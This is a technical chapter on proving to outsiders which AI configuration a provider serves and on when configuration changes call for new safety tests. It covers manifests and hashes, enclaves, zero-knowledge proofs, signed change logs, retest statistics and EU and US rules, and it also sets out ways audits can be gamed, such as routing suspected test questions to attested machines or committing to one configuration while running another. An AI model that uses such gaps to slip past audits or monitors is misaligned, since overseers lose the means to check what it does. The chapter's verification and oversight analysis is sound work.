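Outside testers infer a change from a system's answers, but the provider knows which weights, prompt and filters it has loaded. It must convince outsiders of this, preferably without showing them the weights. Methods range from a simple list of hashes, which takes almost no computing, to a cryptographic proof, which can take dozens of times as much computing as generating the answer.

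### A manifest and its hash

A manifest is a file that lists every component of a configuration with its hash. The provider hashes the whole list, and the resulting hash identifies the configuration. Programmers already do something similar with lockfiles, which pin the exact version of every package a program depends on. Ristea and Mavroudis include lockfiles among the stable references of ordinary software.

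Suppose a system prompt contains the sentence "Never explain how to enter someone else's network", and the provider changes "Never" to "Rarely". (The hashes below are invented and shortened. Real ones typically have 64 characters.)

| Component | Hash before the edit | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4e91 | 4e91 |
| System prompt | b07c | 19fa |
| Filters and their thresholds | 63d8 | 63d8 |
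| Sampling settings | 0a5e | 0a5e |
| Serving software | f216 | f216 |
| The whole list | 7d35 | c2e8 |

Anyone comparing the two lists can tell that the prompt changed, but not how. Correcting a spelling mistake would have changed the same two rows. If the prompt contains the current date, the identifier would also change every day, so the provider should hash a template with a blank for the date, along with the rule for filling it in.

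The provider can publish the last row and keep everything else secret. This commits the provider to the contents without revealing them, because nobody can work backwards from a hash to the file, and in practice nobody can construct a different file with the same hash. An outsider could still guess a short component, such as the temperature, by hashing every plausible value and seeing which one matches, so the provider adds a long random number, called a salt, to each component before hashing it.

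Later, the provider can give an auditor the prompt, its salt and the other hashes on the list. The auditor hashes the prompt with the salt, recomputes the hash of the list and compares it with the one published on the day of the safety test. If they match, the auditor has confirmed, without seeing the weights, that the prompt is exactly the one the provider committed to. With all the files and suitable hardware, an auditor could also rebuild the configuration after the provider has retired it and repeat the test.

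The auditor still cannot tell whether the service ever used those files. A provider could publish the hash of a cautious configuration and run a different one.

### Signed files and build records

A digital signature shows who approved a file. The developer signs the hash of the weights with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key's holder signed this exact file. A cloud company that downloads signed open weights can confirm that nobody altered them on the way.

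Signed supply-chain records extend this to the file's history. Each step of a build gets a signed statement of its inputs and outputs, for example that a certain training program turned weights with one hash into weights with another. An auditor can then trace a fine-tuned model back to the original. This takes little more time than hashing the files, but it relies on the signers to tell the truth and protect their keys. The records also don't show which file the host actually runs, so a host could check the signature and later load a cheaper 4-bit copy.

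### Trusted execution environments

To connect the files to the running service, a provider can use a trusted execution environment (TEE), also called an enclave. This is a sealed part of a computer with encrypted memory, which even the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. It can identify its software to a distant user through remote attestation, which Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe in roughly these steps:

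1. When the enclave starts, a secure chip records hashes of the firmware and the software image.
2. The software inside creates a fresh pair of encryption keys.
3. The chip signs the hashes and the new public key with a secret key that nobody can extract from it.
4. The user checks the signature with the chip vendor's public key and compares the hashes with those of software they trust.
5. The user encrypts a prompt so that only this enclave can read it.

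Weights are usually too large to include in the software image, so they are loaded later. The software in the image then hashes them and includes the hash in a further attestation, which any user can check without having the weights.

Schnabl and colleagues use this to bind a safety test to a model when the developer won't share the weights and the auditor won't share the questions. Both send their material, encrypted, to an enclave. The enclave hashes the model, the test code and the questions, runs the test and publishes an attestation that ties the three hashes to the score. Before users talk to the model, another enclave fetches this attestation, hashes the weights it was given and stops if they are not the audited ones. Every reply comes with an attestation linking the model, the prompt, the reply and the score. A user who gets a harmful answer can prove to a regulator that it came from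 the audited model.

With this protocol, nobody could attach the 1.2% figure to other weights, either deliberately or by mixing up files. If a judge model did the scoring, the evaluator would also have to load the judge into the enclave to prove which version ran.

The prototype ran a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of CPU cores without an enclave, and $0.12 on a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues summarise the overhead as 2.2 times the cost of CPU inference and 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but 21.7 matches the ratio between the CPU and GPU prices without the enclave. By their prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, so 1,000 answers of 300 tokens each would take 45 hours, compared with 25 minutes at the GPU's speed.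 Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as low as five times with GPUs that support attestation.

The experiment used the 4-bit copy because memory was limited. The protocol lets a developer attest that such a copy came from the full model, so that auditing the copy can substitute for auditing the original. But the copy may still behave differently. In 500 prompts from a toxicity benchmark, the 4-bit model gave 12 toxic answers and the 16-bit version gave 13. This is encouraging, but with so few cases the true rates could differ by almost two percentage points.

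### Attested inference as a commercial service

Companies including Phala, NEAR AI and Venice already sell inference in enclaves, mainly to customers who want to keep their prompts private. According to Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, OpenAI announced in November that it was testing private inference. In the arrangement Miller describes, auditors compare the chip's certificate with published hashes of public source code. Readers of a six-month-old safety result need to know what ran on a given day, and auditors can still find out because public logs keep old certificates.

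According to Miller, enclave-based providers carry at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that pass through OpenRouter each day. A certificate also doesn't make the whole service secure. OpenRouter disconnected three providers after the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. Phala was apparently one of the three, although it runs only enclave-based inference. The disconnection alone does not show whether a secret leaked from an enclave or from the systems around it.

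Users of an enclave also have to trust the chip maker. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation depends on the vendor's master keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing. Attestation also excludes hardware without the necessary features, among which Song names Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium chips. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several vendors' hardware, so that each reader can choose whom to trust. But breaking any one enclave would then leak the weights and the questions.

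### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

With a cryptographic proof, people checking the configuration don't have to trust the chip maker. The provider commits to the weights, computes an answer, and produces a proof that these weights turn this prompt into this answer. Anyone with the commitment and the proof can check it. The proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing else about the weights.

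Checking can take much less work than repeating the computation. Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying matrices, and Freivalds' check, an old method for testing a matrix product, shows how a shortcut is possible. Suppose a provider claims that C = AB, where

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8] and C = [19 22; 43 50]

Suppose a provider claims that multiplying A = [1 2; 3 4] by B = [5 6; 7 8] gives C = [19 22; 43 50] (semicolons separate the rows). After the provider has committed to C, the checker picks a random vector, such as r = (1, 2). Then Br = (17, 23) and A(Br) = (63, 143). Cr is also (63, 143), so the claim passes. If the provider had written 21 instead of 22, the first entry of Cr would have been 61 and the claim would have failed. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, the check takes about 75 million multiplications instead of 125 billion. A false C can pass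 if r is unlucky, so real systems draw random numbers from an enormous range. They also use more elaborate methods that let the checker work without A and B.

*Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype the company developed with academic and industry collaborators. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the prototype's measured performance. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system for open-weight models. The older zkLLM is a useful comparison. Its overhead figure comes from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), and its other figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

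| System | Model | Overhead over ordinary inference | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 72 to 94 times per GPU | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 17 seconds on 24 threads |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 41 to 50 times | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds on one core |
| zkLLM | Models with 7 billion parameters | 341 times | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds |

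The overheads have different baselines. Pogorelec's figures compare FlashProve with an efficient installation on eight GPUs, whereas Solberg compares Sable with its own engine for the same integer arithmetic. FlashProve also needs 39 minutes to commit to the weights, but one commitment covers about 16 million requests.

These costs are too high for all of a provider's traffic but reasonable for a safety test. Solberg puts the price of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, so proving 1,000 answers of that length would cost $64. After the test, the provider could commit to all its replies and prove only those that an auditor picks at random. If 1% of replies came from some other configuration, 300 proofs would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of exposing at least one of them and would cost about $19.

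However, all three systems prove an integer version of the model, because ordinary floating-point results depend on the order of the additions. The integer version is a different configuration from the floating-point one. According to Solberg, Sable's most likely next token matched that of the 16-bit Qwen2.5-32B at 86.3% of positions in a sample of text. For FlashProve, the mismatch with the 16-bit model was 6.8% on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. A provider that wants to prove its answers has to serve the integer version, and an evaluator has to run the safety test on that version too.

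The proofs also cover different parts of a reply. By default, a FlashProve proof checks a single token. It does not check sampling, and a reply that the provider has cut short passes as complete. Sable's proofs cover every token, the sampling and the stopping rule, but they are not zero-knowledge. Closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so Sable suits open models and auditors who are allowed to see the weights. Anthropic supplies machine-checked proofs of FlashProve's protocol but does not promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code all match.

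The start-up Attestable announced a commercial version of such proofs in August 2026. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* lists a 16,000-token limit and integer arithmetic among its current restrictions, and describes the performance figures as alpha results from one GPU.

Song designed FlashProve-Next to avoid the integer version. The provider publishes one commitment to the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule, and serves the model as usual. A background program then proves that randomly chosen pieces of the computation were done correctly, allowing for rounding. If a share σ of the computation is wrong, k random checks all miss it with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. Song makes this probability less than about 1 in 2¹⁰⁵, because a dishonest provider could retry many times until the checks missed the errors. For each of three groups of computations, that takes 105 checks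 at σ = 0.5 and 691 at σ = 0.1.

At the default threshold of 0.5, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song chose this threshold to catch providers that save money by using a cheaper model, and it may be adequate for that purpose. It is much too loose for a safety claim, since changing the first ten words of a long answer can turn a refusal into compliance. The method is also still slow, taking 450 seconds of GPU time for one proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

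### Running the computation again

A checker who has the weights can run the model again. This takes less computation than a proof, and it is faster than the original run because the checker already has the reply and can process its tokens in parallel. The checker also needs the complete prompt, including hidden parts, and the seed that controlled the random draws.

Rerunning the same configuration may not reproduce the output exactly, because rounding varies between machines, as *Hawkeye* (2026) explains for different GPUs. *DiFR* (2025) therefore tests whether the differences are small enough to be numerical noise. The provider and the checker agree on a specification that covers the weights, precision, sampling settings and seed. The checker then scores each token by how well it fits that specification.

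Suppose the seed produces a random number between 0 and 1, and the model refuses if the number is below its probability of refusing. The provider's machine calculates this probability as 0.700 and the checker's as 0.698. If the random number is 0.42, both models refuse. If it is 0.699, the provider's model refuses and the checker's does not, although both ran the same configuration. A rare mismatch this close to the boundary therefore doesn't indicate a different configuration, but a mismatch at 0.42 suggests different weights or a different prompt.

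*EigenAI* (2026) instead tries to eliminate the noise. Its providers use software containers identified by hash, fixed drivers, one type of GPU per request and arithmetic that does not depend on batch size. They sign a receipt for every answer. Users accept answers by default, but if an answer is disputed, other parties rerun the computation and vote.

All this is easy to do with open weights but hard with closed ones. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) combines recomputation with an enclave. The provider records the numbers that pass between blocks of the model's layers, along with their hashes. The client picks a block, and an enclave loads that block's weights and recomputes it, so the client never sees the weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a smaller check, in which the provider commits to the whole computation and then opens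 the values along a path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.44 milliseconds, while a full zkLLM proof took 388 seconds. But the client sees only a few of the values, and the provider has to reveal the weights that go with them.

### What the proofs leave out

None of these methods shows that a configuration is safe. A model that answers 12 of 1,000 harmful requests and one that answers 900 can have equally valid certificates. An attested audit guarantees only that a particular test gave a particular score. If the judge model wrongly flagged five answers, the attested score includes those errors.

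The hash covers only what the provider puts into it. In the invented service with two filters, suppose the model runs in an enclave and the output filter runs on an ordinary server. If the provider switches the filter off, the harmful-answer rate rises from 1.2% to 3.0%, but the certificates stay the same. Song leaves external classifiers out of the first version of FlashProve-Next, though the provider could give each one its own commitment. For a service like Claude Fable 5, which passed some requests to an older model, a complete proof would have to cover both models and the rule for switching between them.

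Routing creates a similar gap, because the benchmark evasion in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) would still work if the provider sent only suspected audit questions to the attested machine. Users therefore need a certificate with every reply, or at least the right to demand one afterwards.

### A signed change log

A much cheaper option is for the provider to keep a log of every change and let auditors inspect it. Each entry would contain the time, the old and new manifest hashes, the reason for the change and the share of traffic affected. The provider signs the entry and chains it to the one before:

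hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, entryₜ)

Here H is the hash function and hₜ is the hash after entry t. The provider publishes only hₜ, and auditors read the entries under a confidentiality agreement. If the provider rewrites an old entry, the hashes from that entry onward no longer match the copies that outsiders have kept.

The log can cover the filters, routing rules and gradual rollouts that an enclave tends not to cover. It does not slow the service down or require special chips. It also suits the known cases, most of which look more like routine updates and mistakes than attempts to deceive. With such a log, an auditor could have looked up which configurations were in service at any hour during the GPT-4o episode.

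The objection is that outsiders must trust the provider to keep the log accurately. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) applies signatures, independent timestamps and an append-only log to records of AI agents' actions. The system detected all three kinds of tampering in its tests, but Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record, and that no later check would detect it. Song likewise rejects signed receipts because they come from the party that might be cheating. An honest provider's log can also be incomplete. Anthropic did not know about its serving faults for part of August 2025, so a log of deliberate changes would not have identified them as faults.

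Still, a signed log is better than an unsigned assurance, because the provider has to make a specific claim at a specific time and cannot quietly withdraw it. Outsiders can then look for contradictions, such as a monitor detecting new weights on a day with no entry, and the auditor can ask the provider to explain them. The auditor can also pick past requests at random, ask for the files behind them and run them again. These checks would probably miss a false entry about a filter that affects one request in 10,000. For changes like that, the auditor needs access to the provider's deployment systems or must trust the entry.

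## When a change calls for a new safety test

A provider may make dozens of changes to a system after its last safety test, such as rewording a prompt, adding a filter rule or moving to cheaper hardware. The provider could hardly release anything if every change required a full new test, but without any retesting, the result on file would soon no longer describe the system in use.

### What makes a change material

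A change to the configuration is material if it means people can no longer rely on an earlier safety result. Whether a change is material depends on the claim they base on that result. If the claim is that a service's harmful-answer rate is below 2%, a change that raises the true rate from 0.8% to 0.9% is not material, although it makes the published figure slightly wrong. Loosening a biology filter may be material to a claim about weapons but not to one about voting. An evaluator can make the term precise by stating the claim with a margin, such as "no more than one percentage point worse than the tested version".

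Before testing, the provider knows only what kind of change it made, which is a poor guide to the size of the effect. A one-line instruction to be brief measurably lowered Claude Code's performance. Changing the batch size alters the arithmetic behind every answer, yet it changed hardly any safety verdicts in Kadadekar's first experiment.

It also matters who decides whether a change is material. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a provider may tune a new configuration to pass the expected checks and still classify it as the same system. A provider that is free to define "material" can classify a new configuration as the same system without any tuning.

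### Three rules and five changes

Evaluators could retest after every change, on a fixed schedule, or only when a change passes some threshold. Each rule fails in some cases, as five ordinary changes illustrate.

| Change | After every change | Every six months | Above a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security patch to a filter | Users stay exposed while the test runs | The patch goes out at once, but side effects can last for months | Depends on whether the threshold covers filters |
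| One-line prompt edit | Catches a bad edit, at the same cost as checking a spelling correction | Misses an edit that lasts a week | Misses it if the threshold measures the size of the edit |
| Lower numerical precision | Catches a large effect | Catches a large effect, late | Misses it if the threshold concerns only training |
| New tool | Works only if the test has tasks that use the tool | Same weakness | Usually caught, because a new tool is easy to notice |
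| Many small updates | Can pass every update and miss the total | Catches the total, late | Each update stays below the threshold |

Testing after every change is practical when the test is automatic, because a program can send a few thousand prompts overnight. Expert tests take longer. For most serious risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for designing, running and analysing an evaluation. At that pace, a team doing one evaluation at a time could finish about a dozen a year, too few to retest after every change to a product like Claude Code, whose setup changed six times in under seven weeks.

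Testing on a fixed schedule is easy to enforce because outsiders can see when a test is overdue, but it is likely to miss short-lived changes. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o was in service for about five days, so a single test day every six months would have had roughly a 3% chance of falling in that period. Lasting changes go untested for half the interval between tests, on average. The field also has no agreed interval. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and a review of 87 papers, lists the best timing as an open question.

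Thresholds save the most work, but they have to rely on something the provider can measure without running the full test, such as the amount of extra training. A training threshold would miss every prompt edit, because editing a prompt involves no training. A threshold on the number of words changed would also miss some important edits, because replacing "Never" with "Rarely" weakens a prohibition by changing only one word.

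The new tool exposes a weakness in all three rules. Suppose that when the evaluator tested the bank's chatbot, it could only look up accounts, and it can now also issue refunds. Sending the old 1,000 requests again would show whether the chatbot still refuses to explain burglary, but none of them involves a refund. The evaluator needs a new test, with new tasks and a new definition of harm.

A sensible arrangement therefore combines the rules. Light automatic tests run after every change, full tests run when a light test or the kind of change raises concern, and scheduled tests catch problems the others miss. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, takes this approach. It includes trigger points at which a company runs lighter or full evaluations, and a review of the framework at least once a year or after material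 changes.

### How many prompts a retest needs

Suppose the old version gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and the evaluator wants to notice if the new version gives them to 2%. The evaluator sends n prompts to each version. If p₁ and p₂ are the true rates, the difference between the two measured rates varies by chance with a standard error of

SE = √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a change when the measured difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the true difference has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond that limit, because a normally distributed value exceeds a point 0.84 standard deviations below its average 80% of the time. The true difference of 0.01 must therefore equal 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

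n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 0.01² = 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

With 1,000 prompts per version, the test would detect the doubling only about 45% of the time.

These figures assume a perfect judge. The judge in the earlier worked example caught 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless ones. On average, it would flag 1.40% of the old version's answers and 2.29% of the new one's. This gap is smaller than it would be with a perfect judge, and the results vary more by chance, so the evaluator needs about 3,500 prompts per version.

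Providers often want to show that an update did no harm. Suppose the old version gives 10 harmful answers in 1,000 and the new one gives 18. The difference is 0.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.53 and a 95% interval from −0.2 to 1.8 points. This difference is not statistically significant, but that does not show that the versions are equally safe, because the data are compatible with both no change and a near tripling of the harmful-answer rate.

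A rule that approves every update without a statistically significant difference in test results would also make it easier for providers to pass by testing less. With 100 prompts per version, even a rise from one harmful answer to four is not significant.

A non-inferiority test instead starts from the null hypothesis that the new version is worse by at least some margin, here one percentage point, and the provider has to collect enough data to reject it. At the one-sided 5% level, the measured difference plus 1.645 standard errors must be below one point. In the example with 10 and 18 harmful answers, the sum is 1.7 points, so the update fails.

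If both versions really have a rate of 1%, the true difference is zero and lies 0.01 below the margin. For 80% power, this distance must equal 1.645 + 0.84 standard errors:

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.99) / 0.01² = 6.175 × 0.0198 / 0.0001 ≈ 1,200

The number is lower than 2,300 mainly because both versions now have a rate of 1%, which varies less by chance than a rate of 2%, and partly because a one-sided 5% test is less strict than a two-sided one. The lower number does not mean that proving safety is easier than finding harm. If the new version's true rate were 1.5%, still within the margin, the provider would need about 6,100 prompts per version for an 80% chance of showing this.

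Sending the same prompts to both versions can reduce the work, because prompts that get the same verdict from both add nothing to the difference. Suppose each version gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, and half of those prompts are the same for both versions. Then only 1% of prompts get different verdicts, and the 1,200 falls to about 620. Using the same prompts is especially useful after a change of numerical precision, when most verdicts should match.

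When small updates add up, evaluators need to compare new versions with a fixed baseline. Suppose each of ten updates raises the harmful-answer rate by 0.2 percentage points, taking it from 1% to 3%. An evaluator who compares each version only with the previous one, using 2,300 prompts per version, has at most about a 10% chance of detecting any given increase. Comparing the tenth version with the original would almost certainly reveal the rise. Drug researchers call the same problem biocreep, where each new medicine is shown to be not much worse than the last, but the standard slowly falls. To compare against the original, the provider needs to keep either that configuration or its recorded answers. If the provider uses the recorded answers, the current judge should score them again.

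Testing every update also produces more false alarms. If a developer tests 50 harmless updates in a year, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%. Developers should therefore respond to an alarm by repeating the test with fresh prompts, and roll back the update only if the result holds up or the first result was serious enough on its own.

### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the code of practice is a voluntary way to meet those duties. Before releasing such a model, a provider that has signed the code sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report, which explains why the systemic risks (large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons) are acceptable. Under the European Commission's text, the provider must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification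 "has been materially undermined".

The examples include a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances (what it is in a position to do) through "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute". They also include serious incidents and material changes in how people use the model. If the trigger is a deliberate change the provider makes to the model, the provider has to finish the update and the risk assessment behind it before the change reaches the market. It need not repeat parts of the old assessment that still apply.

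The bank's new refund tool would fit these examples if it created a systemic risk, which it presumably would not. The examples do not include prompts or filters, but the provider must include the system prompt in the Model Report, and the code lists filtering of inputs and outputs as a safety measure. On a natural reading, a provider that relied on a filter to justify a model's biological risk would therefore have to update the report before substantially loosening that filter. A prompt edit that affects only tone would not require an update. The code gives no reason to delay a patch that strengthens a filter, since the patch supports the justification.

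The code also requires providers to write some triggers in advance. The Model Report must state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and if any of them occurs, that is a ground for updating the report. This is a good way to handle filters and prompts, because a provider can name the exact safeguard its argument depends on. How useful the conditions are depends on how specific the provider makes them.

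The code also requires an updated report on a provider's most capable models at least every six months. The provider may skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for every identified risk. A provider might argue that changing a filter doesn't alter the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances, but that argument may fail because the code's list of affordances and other risk sources is broad enough to include model configurations.

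To count as similarly safe or safer, a model must meet three conditions. First, the provider foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise. Second, the model's scores on light benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities are no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. Third, the provider knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safety measures that could materially increase the risk. The second condition resembles a non-inferiority test, but the code does not quantify "negligible", and it allows providers to disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. Under the code, the safety margin must still be wide enough to cover measurement errors.

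The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared. That should limit biocreep, since a provider cannot compare each new model with the last untested one. If a model loses its status as a reference, the provider has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it had skipped.

Under a separate rule in the AI Act, high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, need a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". In this assessment, the provider shows that the system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance do not count. These duties will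 not apply before December 2027.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a transparency report before or while deploying a new model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

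This law requires a report on a substantially modified model, but it requires a justification only when a large developer materially modifies its safety framework. It doesn't specify any test that the developer has to repeat. Ristea and Mavroudis summarise the law more broadly, as a requirement to disclose and justify any substantial modification.

The law does not define "substantially modified" but requires each large developer to publish a framework describing how it decides when a model has been modified enough to require a new report. The law also requires the developer to comply with its own framework, which makes its definition binding. A developer would have to report a new system prompt or filter if its definition includes safeguards, but not if it is limited to changes in the weights. Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg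 Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic has also proposed a federal rule under which developers would update their system cards if models are "substantially modified".

New York's rules will take effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the final amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's phrase and also lets large developers define it, although they must describe their approach "in detail". A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations.

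The New York law also requires large developers to file a statement with a new state office and renew it after any "material change" in the company's ownership, addresses or contacts. Changing a filter would not trigger a renewal. The office may consider further reporting requirements by regulation, so it could later define what counts as a substantial modification.

### Thresholds in company frameworks

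Companies have tried several kinds of threshold. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment when a model was notably more capable, defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute. This measure combines computing power with improvements in training methods. The policy also called for a full assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated. The second trigger directly addresses the problem of small updates, but neither trigger would have applied to a filter change.

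Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, puts more weight on Risk Reports, which have their own rules on scope, timing and external review. The company gave its conclusions about its models' risks in February and August 2026. A periodic report can cover filters and prompts as well as weights, if its writers know what changed. But a change that lasts only weeks may be over before the next report comes out.

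OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 comes closer to a test of whether the old result still applies. It covers significant changes in deployment conditions, such as releasing the weights or adding major features, that make an existing capabilities or safeguards report no longer reasonably applicable. It also covers incremental updates with unexpectedly large capability gains. Removing a filter that a safeguards report relied on would plausibly count, but a one-line prompt edit would count only if someone recognised its importance beforehand.

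In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI added reviews at fixed stages, before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release. The company also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. A developer can't easily avoid a stage review by calling a change minor, because a model either moves to the next stage or doesn't. But changing a prompt or filter after release doesn't move the model to a new stage, so a review of that change would need another trigger.

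In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 version calls for a further assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Neither criterion would normally require a new test when a filter is loosened, because that changes only who can access the model's capabilities.

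These thresholds reflect the companies' main concern, that a more capable model might be dangerous. They suit tests with safeguards off, but are less suited to claims about the public product, such as the 1.2% harmful-answer rate, because they omit the components that providers can change most quickly.

### Scales, fuel pumps and medical software

Laboratories face a similar question about when to recalibrate their instruments. Guidance from the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation and the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) describes several methods, including a "staircase", in which the laboratory waits longer before the next calibration if an instrument is comfortably within its permitted error and shortens the interval if it is outside. An evaluator could adjust the time between safety tests in the same way. Like an estimate of drift, this method works for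 routine variation in a service but not for a provider's deliberate changes.

Legal metrology, which covers instruments such as supermarket scales and fuel pumps, has rules for the software inside them. OIML D 31 requires manufacturers to identify the legally relevant software, the part that affects the measurement. The identifier must be inseparable from the software, and the instrument must be able to display it. An inspector can then compare it with the one on the approval certificate. WELMEC 7.2, a guide from the European legal metrology cooperation body, sets similar requirements, which are stricter for instruments in higher risk classes.

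Manufacturers can separate software that isn't legally relevant, such as the part that shows advertisements on a fuel pump, and change it without a new approval. D 31 describes two kinds of update for the legally relevant part. After a "verified" update, an authorised person has to check the instrument before it goes back into use. With a "traced" update, the instrument checks that the new software is authentic and intact and records the installation in a protected log, so nobody has to visit. The authority must approve the new version before either kind of update.

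A provider could borrow the identifier and the log directly, since a manifest hash and a signed change log serve much the same purpose. The separation is harder to copy. A provider can keep billing software separate from a language model, but an instruction about tone passes through the same weights as an instruction about weapons, and either can affect any answer. Approval also means less for an AI system. The authority can use a measuring can to check whether a pump delivers the volume it displays, within a fixed tolerance, but there is no equally complete test of how a model treats harmful requests.

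Medical software offers a closer parallel because developers expect to keep improving it. Since a change in US law in 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. In its December 2024 guidance on AI-enabled devices, the agency asks that the plan include a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The company can later release one of these modifications under the plan, without a new application, but only if the modification passes the tests in the protocol.

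A company that plans to retrain its stroke-detection software on images from a new scanner might agree beforehand that the software must still detect a certain share of strokes in a fixed set of brain scans. Similarly, a provider that wants to move a model to lower numerical precision could agree with an auditor on the prompts, the number per version (1,200) and the one-point margin before anyone sees the results.

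The comparison fails in two ways. A stroke detector has a defined use and can be tested on cases with known diagnoses, whereas people can ask a general chatbot about anything, and attackers adapt to its filters. The FDA can also refuse a plan that is too vague, while California's law lets the developer write its own criteria.

### Urgent fixes

The strictest retesting rule would delay urgent fixes. If someone publishes a jailbreak on Saturday and the provider must test for 20 business days before changing a filter, attackers have about a month to use it. The rule would also have blocked OpenAI's Sunday-night change to GPT-4o's system prompt. It might even discourage providers from looking for weaknesses they could not promptly repair.

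The provider and the auditor can remove most of this conflict by agreeing in advance on a plan that sets out which fixes may go out at once, which quick checks come first, and what has to follow. US medical regulation already treats some security fixes this way. A company that changes a device's software solely to strengthen its cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device, generally has to document the change but not apply again. A plan for a hosted model might read as follows.

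| Change | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Filter patch that only blocks more | Replay stored requests and answers through the new filter | Full filter test within a week |
| Urgent prompt edit | Automatic test on a few hundred prompts | Non-inferiority test within two days, rollback if it fails |
| Lower numerical precision | Non-inferiority test on paired prompts | Routine monitoring |
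| New tool | New test with tasks that use the tool | Gradual rollout |
| Minor update | Automatic test | Comparison with the original version every quarter |

The replay is quick because a filter can screen stored text without the model generating anything. It shows whether the patch stops the known attack and how many harmless requests it blocks by mistake. A patch that only blocks more should not increase the number of harmful answers, so the risk of releasing it early is small. But the provider has to check that the patch only blocks requests. Claude Fable 5's classifiers, for example, passed some requests to an older model. In a service like that, a stricter filter sends more users to a different model.

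A few hundred prompts are too few to show that an urgent prompt edit is harmless, but they can catch a disaster, such as a model that starts to comply with half of all harmful requests. The provider accepts some uncertainty for the next two days to close a known hole, which seems reasonable if the hole is serious. The plan should specify who may declare an emergency and require a log entry each time. Otherwise, a provider in a hurry could describe every change as urgent.

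Some checks will remain too slow for any emergency plan. For models that could help build biological weapons, METR's template calls for the company to verify that attackers cannot find a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly any request, in thousands of hours of trying. The company cannot repeat that exercise after each patch, but it can save the successful attacks and rerun them automatically, then repeat the full exercise after redesigning the safeguards.

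### How long an audit stays valid

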